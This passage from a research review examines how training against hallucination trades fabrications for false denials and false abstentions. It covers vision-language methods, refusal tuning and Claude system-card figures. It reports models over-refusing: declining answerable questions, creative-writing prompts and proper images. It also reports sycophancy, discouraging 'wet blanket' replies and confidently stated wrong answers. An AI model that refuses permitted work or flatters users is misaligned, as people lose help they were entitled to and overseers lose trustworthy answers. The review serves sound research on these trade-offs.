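VCD also raised the share of free descriptions that mentioned an absent object, from 21.6% to 25.4% without sampling. Scores on MME, a broader test of perception and reasoning, fell too. This is strong evidence that VCD and a related method in the same study don't do what their designers intended, at least in these models.

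### Fewer omissions, more fabrications

*Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off as one between omissions (false denials) and fabrications. On POPE's COCO questions, VCD reduced omissions and increased fabrications, and on the adversarial version it made LLaVA-1.5-7B less accurate overall. In the figures from Yin and colleagues for that version, omissions fell from 23.8% to 15.0% of present objects, while fabrications rose from 9.0% to 21.2% of absent ones.

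The two papers share authors, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. They also disagree about how much VCD lowers accuracy. Si and colleagues report 79.3% after VCD and Yin and colleagues report 81.9%, apparently for the same model and questions.

Si and colleagues argue that the two errors have different causes. In one of their examples, a model denies that a person is holding a spoon, although some of its attention heads focused on the spoon. They think the model detected the spoon, but with too little confidence to report it. In another, a model shown a toilet reports a sink, probably because the two often appear together in its training pictures.

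They then changed how strongly the model attended to different regions of the picture. Strengthening attention to the regions it already focused on most led to more "yes" answers, even when the object was absent, while strengthening attention to the regions it focused on least led to more "no" answers, even when the object was present. Greater attention to part of a picture can therefore make a model say yes or no more often without making it better at telling whether an object is there.

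Their own remedy strengthens attention around the centre of the regions the model focuses on most. They reason that these regions cluster when the object is present and scatter when it isn't, so the centre is informative only when the object is present. They report higher accuracy on all three COCO versions of POPE, including a rise from 83.6% to 85.8% on the adversarial one.

These results need checking. The three versions differ only in the absent objects, so a model that always picks its most likely answer should have the same hit rate in each. But the published accuracy and F1 scores imply hit rates of about 82%, 83% and 78% for the remedy. For VCD on the random version, they also imply a false-alarm rate slightly below zero, which is impossible. The scores for the unmodified model don't have this problem. The remedy may work, but its published scores aren't reliable evidence of how it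 affects the two kinds of error.

### Do ordinary answers get worse?

If training only taught a model to deny things, we would expect it to do worse on ordinary questions. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, developed a training method called SENTINEL and compared it with several earlier ones. These are some of the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

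| Training | Descriptions with a hallucination | VQAv2 | TextVQA | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 78.5% | 58.2% | 46.9% |
| HA-DPO | 37.0% | 77.6% | 56.7% | 47.7% |
| RLAIF-V | 7.8% | 75.2% | 55.1% | 35.4% |
| TPO | 5.6% | 75.9% | 55.3% | 40.1% |
| SENTINEL | 4.3% | 78.4% | 58.2% | 47.6% |

VQAv2 asks general questions about pictures, and TextVQA asks about text that appears in them. All three earlier methods in the table lowered both scores, RLAIF-V and TPO by about three points. SENTINEL reduced hallucination the most and barely changed either score, although a small change in answer bias might not show up in them. SENTINEL also raised the model's scores on science questions (from 66.8% to 69.2%) and on MM-Vet, a test of mixed skills (from 31.0 to 32.6).

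RLAIF-V seems the most likely case of a shift towards "no". It hallucinated far less in its descriptions, yet lost more than 11 points on HallusionBench's questions. In the comparison by Wadhawan and colleagues, its POPE F1 fell from 85.9 to 78.9. Since it was inventing far fewer objects in descriptions, the drop probably came from saying "no" to more of the objects that were there. This is only a guess, because neither set of scores includes the share of "yes" answers.

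SENTINEL may have done less damage because of its training data. The model describes pictures one sentence at a time, and two object detectors check each sentence. Training then favours a sentence whose objects are all present over one that mentions an absent object. The 8,600 training examples all come from descriptions, so the model never practises answering "no". Its accuracy on the yes/no questions in another test, AMBER, still rose from 71.5% to 76.1%.

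A model can also hallucinate less by describing less. Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, checked for this by counting how many of the objects in an image the model's description mentioned. A model trained with EOS, an earlier method, had a lower hallucination rate than the untrained model but mentioned fewer of the objects that were there. In a separate test, its descriptions were also about 21% shorter.

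Sarkar and colleagues' own method, HALVA, penalises only the incorrect words in a response, such as "toothpick" in a description of a picture without one. A second part of the training keeps the model's other predictions close to those of the original. HALVA reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 50.0% to 41.4%, and made them about 8% shorter. It raised the model's score on the hallucination parts of MME from 648 to 665, while HA-DPO and EOS lowered it to 618 and 607. Sarkar and colleagues also report that HALVA kept or improved the model's performance on general tests.

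For the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, HALVA reduced hallucinated descriptions only from 47.2% to 45.4%, although the MME score rose from 643 to 675. Training that changes a model's behaviour only slightly is less likely to damage its general abilities. That can't explain SENTINEL's results, since it removed more than 90% of the hallucinated descriptions in its main test.

There is less evidence on ordinary questions for video models. VideoHallucer's basic questions could provide some, but Liu, Liu and colleagues didn't report those scores for their attention method. Yoon and colleagues came closer in their answerability experiments by testing the same answerable questions before and after training. But they measured whether models declined to answer, so their results can't show whether a model has started to say "no" to things that are there.

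### How much of the shift is a correction?

Whether a model favours "yes" or "no" depends on the test as well as the model. LLaVA-1.5 strongly favoured "yes" on three of the tests used by Chan and colleagues, and both its versions also favoured "yes" on NaturalBench. But on POPE's random COCO questions, the smaller version said "yes" only 39.2% of the time and missed almost a quarter of the objects that were there. Training that made it say "no" more often could correct its bias towards "yes" on the other four tests but worsen its bias towards "no" on this one.

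After VAPR training, LLaVA-1.5-7B became less inclined to say "yes" on NaturalBench, and its POPE F1 fell by half a point. A small increase in false denials would explain the fall, although POPE F1 was stable or higher in the other five models. The shift on NaturalBench corrected a bias towards "yes" but overshot, taking the share of "yes" answers below one half.

VAPR is the only one of these training methods with direct evidence of more "no" than "yes" answers. RLAIF-V may have had a similar effect, and fine-tuning for answerability made at least some video models decline to answer too often. SENTINEL and HALVA show that training can reduce hallucination, whether by a large or smaller amount, with little loss of general ability. There is too little evidence to conclude that training usually shifts models towards "no", especially since most of it comes from LLaVA-1.5 and other open models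 with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

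## Do language models trained to admit ignorance decline questions they could answer?

A model that answers from memory has no picture to check, so developers usually train it to say "I don't know" instead of "no". The risk is that it will decline questions it could answer (false abstention), rather than wrongly say "no" (false denial). Two experiments that changed only a model's training both found more false abstention afterwards. The amount varied greatly with how the researchers built the training set and what the model's context contained when it answered. Comparisons between finished models are more common, but they can't isolate the effect of the training because the models differ in many other ways.

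### Sorting questions by what the model knows

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess, because every training question comes with an answer, even when the model never learned the relevant fact. The first step of their remedy is to identify those questions by having the model answer the whole training set. Questions it answers correctly form the "certain" set, and the rest form the "uncertain" set.

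In both sets, the training text then gives the question, the correct answer and a question about whether the model is sure, followed by "I am sure" in the certain set or "I am unsure" in the uncertain set. A model that had already answered 1921 for the year of Einstein's prize would learn to repeat that answer and add that it was sure, while a model that had answered 1922 would learn to answer 1921 but add that it was unsure.

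Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty, which is closer to what most people now mean by refusal tuning. In another variant, the model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers are labeled "I am unsure". This sorting doesn't require correct answers, but a model that could answer 90% of the questions would still be trained to express uncertainty about half of them.

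Neither of the paper's two main measures counts the questions a model declined but could have answered. Accuracy is the share of correct answers among the questions the model didn't decline, so a model can raise it by answering only the questions that are easiest for it. The other, average precision, ranks all the answers by confidence and measures how many of the most confident ones are right. R-Tuning scored higher on it than ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 single-task comparisons, with the largest gain, from 51.9% to 68.9%, for a 13-billion-parameter model on the MMLU exam. Average precision rises when confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, but also when the model gets more answers right. It doesn't depend on how confident the model must be to answer rather than decline.

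### When the search results are useless

Many systems now search for documents and give them to the model along with the question. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how refusal training affects a model used this way. They repeatedly sampled answers from Qwen-2.5-7B to find which questions it could answer. They then trained it with a form of R-Tuning that uses "I don't know" as the correct response to the questions it couldn't.

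Their second method, in-context fine-tuning, adds documents to the training prompts. In one version all the documents are irrelevant, and the target is the correct answer if the model can already give it and "I don't know" if it can't.

The published rates fit a test of 300 questions, of which the original model knew 152, so we can work out how many of each kind every version declined:

| Documents supplied | Questions | Original model | R-Tuning | Trained with irrelevant documents |
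|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 152 known | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| None | 148 unknown | 8 | 41 | 25 |
| Ten irrelevant | 152 known | 54 | 103 | 41 |
| Ten irrelevant | 148 unknown | 55 | 112 | 86 |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 152 known | 0 | 10 | 26 |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 148 unknown | 0 | 11 | 43 |

R-Tuning worked roughly as intended when the model was given no documents. The model declined 33 more of the questions whose answers it didn't know, but also 16 more whose answers it knew.

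When given irrelevant documents, however, even the original model declined about 36% of the questions it knew, almost the same share as of those it didn't know. R-Tuning roughly doubled both figures, to 68% of the questions it knew and 76% of those it didn't, so the model could still barely tell which to decline. Zhou and colleagues suggest that R-Tuning teaches a model to express refusals but somewhat reduces its knowledge and doesn't help it resist misleading material.

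When given irrelevant documents, the model trained with such documents declined fewer known questions than the original model and many more unknown ones. But when one of the ten documents contained the answer, it declined 69 of the 300 questions. All of these refusals were unnecessary, even on questions the model couldn't have answered from memory. Its correct answers fell from 259 to 193, while the R-Tuned model's fell only to 238.

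Two other versions learned only from examples that included a relevant document and always gave the answer. Neither declined any question in any of the three settings. A model seems to stop refusing when this training contains no refusals, and it refuses too much when there are many.

Better refusals didn't bring better calibration either. With ten irrelevant documents, R-Tuning raised the combined share of correct answers and appropriate refusals from 29% to 46%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.325 to 0.408 (lower is better). The versions that never declined had better Brier scores than both versions that did.

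Zhou and colleagues recovered some of the lost answers by comparing the model's uncertainty with and without the documents, to judge whether it could rely on its own memory. They let it abstain only if neither its memory nor the documents seemed good enough. Under this procedure, the original model declined 28% of the questions it could answer from memory when given ten irrelevant documents, compared with 77% under a simple confidence threshold. The model evidently still had information about which questions it could answer, but the documents kept it from using that information.

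### Training only on what the model already knows

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took an ordinary training set and removed the facts that the model didn't know, instead of adding refusals.

Their main method, Recall Rewrite, starts with 3,468 prompts and answers from a collection of conversations written by volunteers. A stronger model splits each answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each. Qwen3-4B, the model to be trained, answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of its five questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. About 79% of the factual claims met this standard. The stronger model then rewrites each answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

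Becker and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the original answers and with three other methods. FLAME trains the model on its own answers to factual prompts. UNIT<sub>cut</sub> removes claims that the model gives a low probability. Evidence Rewrite uses the model's own answers but keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports.

They tested all five models on UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones have false premises, ask about invented concepts, or are real questions in which an invented word replaces a noun. In the table, precision is the share of a model's refusals that fall on unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that it refuses:

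| Training (precision / recall) | False premises | Invented concepts | Replaced nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.1% / 56.6% | 79.0% / 43.9% | 67.7% / 50.7% |
| FLAME | 82.4% / 55.5% | 77.7% / 43.9% | 67.8% / 53.1% |
| UNIT<sub>cut</sub> | 77.8% / 59.1% | 72.5% / 37.7% | 65.9% / 61.7% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 83.5% / 54.8% | 76.4% / 39.1% | 67.2% / 49.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 74.0% / 64.1% | 71.4% / 66.3% | 62.6% / 79.1% |

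Recall Rewrite has the highest recall and the lowest precision in every column. Because the two kinds of question are equally common, we can also calculate how many answerable questions each model refused, and from that its d', the measure of how well it separates the two kinds:

| | Answerable questions refused | Unanswerable questions refused | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False premises** | | | |
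| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.5% | 56.6% | 1.37 |
| Recall Rewrite | 22.5% | 64.1% | 1.12 |
| **Invented concepts** | | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.7% | 43.9% | 1.04 |
| Recall Rewrite | 26.6% | 66.3% | 1.05 |
| **Replaced nouns** | | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.2% | 50.7% | 0.72 |
| Recall Rewrite | 47.3% | 79.1% | 0.88 |

Refusals of answerable questions roughly doubled in all three parts of the test. d', which measures how well a model distinguishes questions it should decline from those it should answer, fell in one part, stayed the same in another and rose in the third. Most of the change therefore seems to come from declining more readily, with little overall improvement in choosing which questions to decline.

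Becker and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off but point out that Recall Rewrite has the best F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) in every part of the test, ranging from 68.7% to 69.9%. But F1 strongly favours refusing on this test. A model that refused every question would score 66.7%, which is higher than ordinary fine-tuning scores on invented concepts (56.4%) or replaced nouns (58.0%).

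However, "answerable" here means only that the question has an answer. A model with four billion parameters doesn't know many of those answers, so some of its extra refusals may have been right. Becker and colleagues have better evidence from a test in which models wrote short biographies of 500 people. The model declined to write four of them after ordinary fine-tuning and 252 after Recall Rewrite. Nearly all of the 252 were people about whom the ordinarily fine-tuned model had made things up. But in a second test, which covered a wider range of subjects, the Recall Rewrite model declined some well-known ones.

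The caution also removed information from the biographies. The number of claims supported by the evidence fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, while the number of unsupported claims fell by more than three quarters, from about 9,000 to about 2,000. The test's headline score, FActScore, rose from 34.1% to 76.4%, but it counts every refusal as a perfectly accurate biography. If the remaining biographies had been no more accurate than before, 252 refusals would still have raised the score to about 67%.

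On a test of following instructions, the Recall Rewrite model declined 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing. These refusals are the clearest false abstentions in the study, because writing a poem requires little or no factual knowledge. They also fully account for the model's lower score on the test.

### The same refusals, different results

Another experiment by Becker and colleagues helps explain where the caution comes from. They made three training sets with the same prompts, 302 refusals and 1,777 answered examples. The sets differed in whether the model knew all, half or none of the factual claims in those answers.

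| Factual claims known to the model | Biographies declined, of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| Half | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| None | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The same 302 refusals led to 214 declined biographies in one case and four in another, so the number of refusals in a training set doesn't by itself determine how often the model will decline. The model probably learns from the contrast between the refusals and the answers. If the answers contain only facts it knows, it learns to decline when it doesn't know. If they also contain facts it doesn't know, it is trained to decline in some cases of ignorance and answer in others, and it mostly answers. The conflicting targets that Zhu and colleagues found in refusal tuning can therefore make a model answer too often.

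This is strong evidence about cause because little else differed, but it comes from one small model and one dataset. The answers with only known facts also contained more claims on average than those with only unknown facts (16.5 against 12.6), and Becker and colleagues didn't control for this difference.

A model can decline more requests and still make more supported claims in total. Becker and colleagues also tested public versions of OLMo 3, a model with seven billion parameters, from successive stages of its training. After fine-tuning, it declined to write 9 of the 500 biographies. After the next stage, preference training with DPO, it declined 200, but the number of supported claims rose from 4,638 to 5,230 because the average biography it wrote contained about 17, up from about nine. A final stage of reinforcement learning raised the refusals to 229 and lowered the supported claims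 to 4,860, still more than after fine-tuning.

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, found something similar in the older OLMo 2 models, using questions that a model must answer from supplied passages. Preference training improved correct refusals at every model size, and improved the accuracy of answers at every size except seven billion parameters. Correct refusals improved most in that model, by a factor of 3.4. A shift towards refusal would produce this pattern, but a single case is weak evidence.

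### What comparisons between models can tell us

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, asked 13 models 5,000 short questions with answers on Wikipedia, such as who relieved General MacArthur in April 1951. They assumed that all the models had seen Wikipedia in training and therefore counted every refusal as false. These are the results for five of the models, with the share of wrong answers worked out from the published rates:

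| Model | Declined | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 31.6% | 11.6% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 19.0% | 24.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.0% | 30.1% | 17.9% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0% | 39.8% | 40.1% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 52.6% | 43.3% | 45.2% |

Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest hallucination rate of all 13 models on this task and falsely refused 56.77% of the questions. But a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee a low hallucination rate. Claude 3 Sonnet declined nearly the same number of questions and was wrong on more than half of those it attempted.

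Models can't always recall facts they saw in training, so 56.77% overestimates false abstention in the strict sense. The two Llama models with 70 billion parameters give a rough idea of the size of the gap. The newer one attempted another 32% of the questions, and its correct answers rose by about 10 points and its wrong answers by about 22. If both models know the same facts, the older one would have got about 30% of those extra questions right, compared with 63% of the questions it did answer. It tended to decline questions it was less likely to get right, but about one in ten of all the questions was still a false abstention.

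Whether that is too cautious depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. GPT-4o's rate of correct answers was 21 percentage points higher than Llama-3.1-405B's, but its rate of wrong answers was almost 32 percentage points higher. If each wrong answer lost one point, Llama would score about 20 and GPT-4o about 9.

Llama-3.1-405B's caution helped in another test by Bang and colleagues, which asks about invented animals, products and other things. It accepted the inventions as real in only 7% of cases, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. But models that often decline questions don't always reject inventions. Claude 3 Haiku declined 64% of the Wikipedia questions but accepted 40% of the inventions.

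### The same model can be bold or cautious

GPT-4o declined hardly any questions in HalluLens, but it was one of the most cautious models in the experiments by Muhamed and colleagues. They took 100 questions that leading models could all answer from a passage of text, and introduced flaws into the question or the passage to create a test of 1,600 items. A passage might give two different revenue figures or leave out the name that the question asks for. The model should still answer if the flaw is mild, but refuse and give a code for the type of flaw if it is serious.

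GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. The instructions probably explain part of the contrast with HalluLens, because Muhamed and colleagues gave the models a list of reasons to refuse, while Bang and colleagues just asked the questions. Every question GPT-4o should have answered also contained a deliberate flaw, so it would presumably refuse a smaller share of ordinary questions. A model's readiness to decline depends at least partly on the task, so a figure from one test doesn't carry over to another.

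Across the models, false refusals and missed refusals had a strong negative correlation (−0.78), which suggests that the models differ mainly in caution. If they differed only in skill, the better ones would make fewer errors of both kinds and the correlation would be positive. Skill still matters, since Claude Sonnet 4 was good at both noticing a flaw and naming it. It had the best result on the test, but gave the right refusal in only 73.0% of the cases that needed one. On a harder version with several documents per question, it scored 36.1% and the best model scored 47.4%.

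Muhamed and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. Expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect, was between 0.406 and 0.580 for answers and between 0.226 and 0.519 for refusals. Refusals were somewhat better calibrated than answers, but still poorly calibrated. The models gave the highest possible confidence to more than 73% of their responses, although only 40% to 69% of them were right. A user who gets a confident refusal from one of these models can't easily tell whether the question was unanswerable.

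### Recent Claude models

These studies mostly used small or older models. For more capable ones, the best figures come from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with each Claude release. The cards include results on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, has complete figures for that model and enough on several others to fill in the rest. The figures marked "about" follow from published net scores:

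| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 49% | about 16% | 35.0% | about 69% | about 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 26.5% | 50% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 58% | about 21% | 21.2% | about 51% | about 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 73.4% | 5.7% | 20.9% | 79% | 22% |

Claude Sonnet 5 gave more wrong answers than Claude Mythos 5, both in total and as a share of the questions it attempted, but its hallucination rate is much lower, at 50% against 79%. Claude Opus 4.8 gave almost the same number of wrong answers as Mythos 5, but its rate is 28 points lower. Mythos 5 answered far more questions correctly, which left fewer questions where it could have admitted ignorance, and it seldom did so.

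A high hallucination rate is a fault even in a model that is usually right, but the rate alone would mislead someone choosing a model for its reliability. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports the same split for Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Fable 5 ranked first among all tested models for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination by this measure.

Sonnet 5 declined a larger share of questions than Sonnet 4.6, by about 11 percentage points. Its share of wrong answers was 8.5 points lower, and its share of correct answers was about two points lower. If Sonnet 4.6 had declined that many more of the questions it attempted, chosen at random, its share of correct answers would have fallen by about six points, so Sonnet 5 seems to have mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. This comparison can't isolate the effect of training against hallucination,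 because the two models differ in many other ways. Anthropic also flagged the second half of Sonnet 5's training run as unhealthy, and warns that the results may partly reflect this problem rather than a specific change in calibration.

Newer Claude models have moved in the other direction. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, was 0.57, slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. (Anthropic used only the public questions this time, so the score isn't comparable with those in the June card.)

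The net score barely changed, so right and wrong answers must have increased by about the same amount. If the two models know the same things, Mythos 5 would have got about half of the extra questions right, so about half of its abstentions on them were false. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, answering at that accuracy is no better on average than abstaining, so neither model's policy is clearly more sensible by that standard. Mythos 5's policy was better for users who are harmed more by a wrong answer than they are helped by a right one.

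Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated factual claims slightly more. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic's current approach to hallucination therefore isn't making every new model decline more questions.

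### Discouraging replies and unwelcome refusals

Caution may also affect a model's tone. In simulated conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, meaning it was less inclined to praise users or approve of bad ideas. It refused harmless requests about as often as Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more of what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic says this may be linked to the drop in sycophancy.

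As with answer bias, a model could praise bad ideas less because it judges ideas better or because it has become less encouraging about all of them. The same combination appears in the September card, according to which Mythos 5.1 is less sycophantic than earlier models but more discouraging than Mythos 5. These two cases don't establish that one change caused the other. Researchers could test this by giving a model matched pairs of good and bad ideas and checking whether it had also become less enthusiastic about the good ones.

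Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 exchanges with an AI system. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then hallucinated ones, then refusals, although they rated the hallucinated answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining the reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Participants did not think that a system that sometimes refused was more accurate when it did answer.

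All the questions in that experiment had known answers, so people might be more forgiving when a question can't be answered. But if developers train a model on ratings like these, they will reward it for inventing an answer rather than admitting it doesn't have one.

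## Which training methods cut fabrication without adding false denials?

Few researchers who propose methods to reduce fabrication count false denials, so most of the evidence is indirect. Most of the methods teach a model to abstain, and their main drawback is that the model stops giving some correct answers. TIDE, a method for vision-language models, has the best evidence that the refusals it teaches depend on what the model was shown. Models trained with it still decline some questions they could answer, and on one test they said "yes" more often after training.

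### Why ignoring the picture costs so little

When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from their questions, models described the images anyway. Ahmed and colleagues designed TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence) to correct this failure.

Fine-tuning lowers a quantity called the loss, which is the average of −log P(correct answer | question, image). A model that makes perfect use of the image can lower it to H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer A once the question Q and the image V are known. A model that ignores the image can lower it to H(A | Q). The gap between them is the information that the image adds:

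H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The more predictable the answers in a training set are, the less a model can reduce its loss by using the image. Suppose the set often includes the question "Is there a dog in the picture?" and the answer is "yes" 95% of the time. A model that ignores the image can give "yes" a probability of 95%, for an average loss of 0.29 bits, while a model that always reads the image correctly has a loss of 0. If half the answers were "no", ignoring the image would give an average loss of 1 bit.

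Ahmed and colleagues tested how predictable real questions are by giving five models 4,751 questions without the images. At least one model was right on 46% of them. Much of this was probably luck, since five random guessers would have done even better on the yes/no and multiple-choice questions. On the remaining open questions, where guessing rarely works, at least one model was right 17.5% of the time.

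Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises a model for answering questions about them. The researchers suggest that, given such an image, the model answers as if it had seen the most typical image for the question.

### How TIDE works

The training has two stages. In the matching stage, the model gets a question and five candidate images and learns to pick the image that belongs to the question. The other four are a wrong image from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray), one from a different domain and two that belong to other questions. A model that ignores images scores all five alike and can do no better than chance, one in five, so the loss penalises it. This stage changes only the projector, which translates images into a form the language model can use.

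In the decline stage, each of 3,000 questions is paired with four images: its own, an all-black one, a wrong one from the same domain and a wrong one from another domain. The model is trained to answer correctly when given the proper image, to say that the black image is blank, and to say that the wrong images don't show what the question asks about. This stage updates the language model but not the projector.

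The theory gives the matching stage only limited support because the paper's proof covers a different contrast, based on how much each image raises the probability of the correct answer. Training with that contrast left the rate of unsupported answers near its original level. When applied alone, the matching stage the researchers used raised that rate in Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the decline stage.

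### What TIDE gained and what it cost

An unsupported answer here is one that treats a blank or wrong image as if it showed what the question asks about. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten models on 1,000 new questions, each with the same four kinds of image, and trained some models several times with different random seeds. In all 15 configurations, TIDE reduced the rate of unsupported answers on blank and wrong images, from a range of 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. An automatic judge produced these figures. Comparison with human labels suggests that it overestimates the rates, but both ranked the versions in the same order.

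These are the averages for four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers, blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unsupported answers, wrong image from another domain | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Unsupported answers, wrong image from the same domain | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Proper images declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Blank images are easy to recognise without reading the question. A wrong chest X-ray is much harder to tell from the right one, and the improvement was modest there.

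False abstention ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs, which differed only in random seed. Runs with fewer unsupported answers had more false abstentions. Much of this difference is in the threshold for declining. When the researchers made the start of the decline sentence less likely in one run, false abstentions on a separate set of questions fell from 29.2% to 10.0%, while unsupported answers rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. The lowest rate of unsupported answers among the 15 configurations, 2.9%, came from a run of InternVL3-8B that declined 44.3% of the proper images. A developer who looked only at unsupported answers would have chosen that run, although its accuracy on proper images had fallen from 52.9% to 35.9%.

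A lower threshold for declining can't explain the whole improvement, though. In one run with the decline stage alone, the share of same-domain wrong images the model declined rose from 20.8% to 82.2%, while the share of proper images it declined rose from 8.8% to 22.2%. Youden's J, the difference between the two rates, rose from 0.12 to 0.60. Under the equal-width bell curves described earlier, moving the original model's threshold could have raised J only to about 0.21, so the model had also become better at telling when an image fits the question. It also declined more often when the researchers blurred the proper image, in up to 74.8% of cases.

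Instructing the original model to abstain worked less well. It reduced unsupported answers to 7.0%, but the model declined to answer for 38.0% of the proper images.

False abstentions rose less on MMStar, an existing test of questions that need their images. The researchers added blank and wrong images to the test. After TIDE training, one model's unsupported answers fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while its false abstentions rose from 0.7% to 2.7%. Its accuracy went from 56.3% to 56.7%.

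### Refusals without wrong pictures

The researchers also retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets of examples to find out which ones matter:

| Training examples | Unsupported answers | Proper images declined |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Proper images only | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Proper and blank images | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Proper images, plus generic refusals | 77.3% | 0.4% |
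| False-premise questions about proper images | 73.9% | 1.4% |
| Proper, blank and randomly chosen wrong images | 5.8% | 24.0% |
| TIDE's decline stage | 6.1% | 22.2% |

The generic refusals used the same decline sentence as TIDE but paired it with unanswerable questions about a proper image. The model learned to say the sentence and still answered most questions about blank and wrong images. Two more training runs gave similar results (80.3% and 80.7%).

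Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the model learned to tie these refusals to the wording of the question. In three domains, covering documents and text in photographs, the questions resembled the 36 templates used for the refusals, and the model declined about 60% of blank and wrong images. It declined almost none in the other seven domains. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the model declined only two of the 500 proper images, so even in those three domains it nearly always answered when the image was right. It seems to have learned to check whether the image fits the question, but only when the question looks like the templates.

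The false-premise examples come from LRV-Instruction, an earlier training set in which half the examples reject a false claim about an image that fits the question. Such examples are commonly used to train against hallucination. But learning to say that there is no cat on the lawn doesn't teach a model to notice that the picture shows a kitchen, and training on these examples made the model answer more often when the image didn't fit the question.

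Randomly chosen wrong images worked about as well as wrong images from the same domain, which are harder to recognise as wrong. The difference was less than two percentage points in each of three runs.

### More declining, less denying

On HallusionBench, the yes/no test mentioned earlier, models trained with TIDE's decline stage said "yes" more often about proper images. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B leaned towards "no", saying "yes" to 30% of the questions with an image when the right answer was "yes" for 43%. The trained models said "yes" to between 55% and 67%, and wrong "yes" answers grew from about a third of all mistakes to at least 70%.

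Accuracy didn't improve. Under the test's official grading, it was 56.2% before TIDE and 56.7% after, well within the margin of error. Under a simpler scoring method, which looks for the words "yes" and "no", accuracy on the questions with images fell from 67.1% to 62.0%, and wrong yeses rose from roughly one answer in ten to about one in four. So TIDE taught this model not to answer about the wrong picture, but it also made the model more likely to affirm false claims when it was answering about the correct picture.

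How often a model declines to answer and how often it denies can therefore change independently, even in opposite directions. A developer who trains a model to decline can't assume that it will also deny more, or that fewer unsupported answers mean fewer fabrications of every kind.

Song and colleagues found that models with the option to answer "Unanswerable" gave up more of their "no" answers than of their "yes" answers. That can explain only a little of the shift here, because the trained models declined at most 4% of the image questions, while their share of "yes" answers rose by at least 25 points. Ahmed and colleagues don't identify the cause. Ordinary fine-tuning on short answers might produce the shift on its own, and testing a model trained only on proper images would help show whether it does. The HallusionBench results also come from a single seed of one model.

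### Rewarding an honest confidence

Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a text-only model to decide whether to abstain based on how likely it was to be right. They started with the scoring rule described earlier, in which the penalty for a wrong answer depends on a confidence threshold *t*. They picked a random threshold for each training example and stated the rule in the prompt.

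This version failed because the model declined about equally often whatever threshold the prompt gave. It declined too much even when *t* was 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty and declining can never help. Training won't necessarily find the right policy, even when the rule makes that policy optimal.

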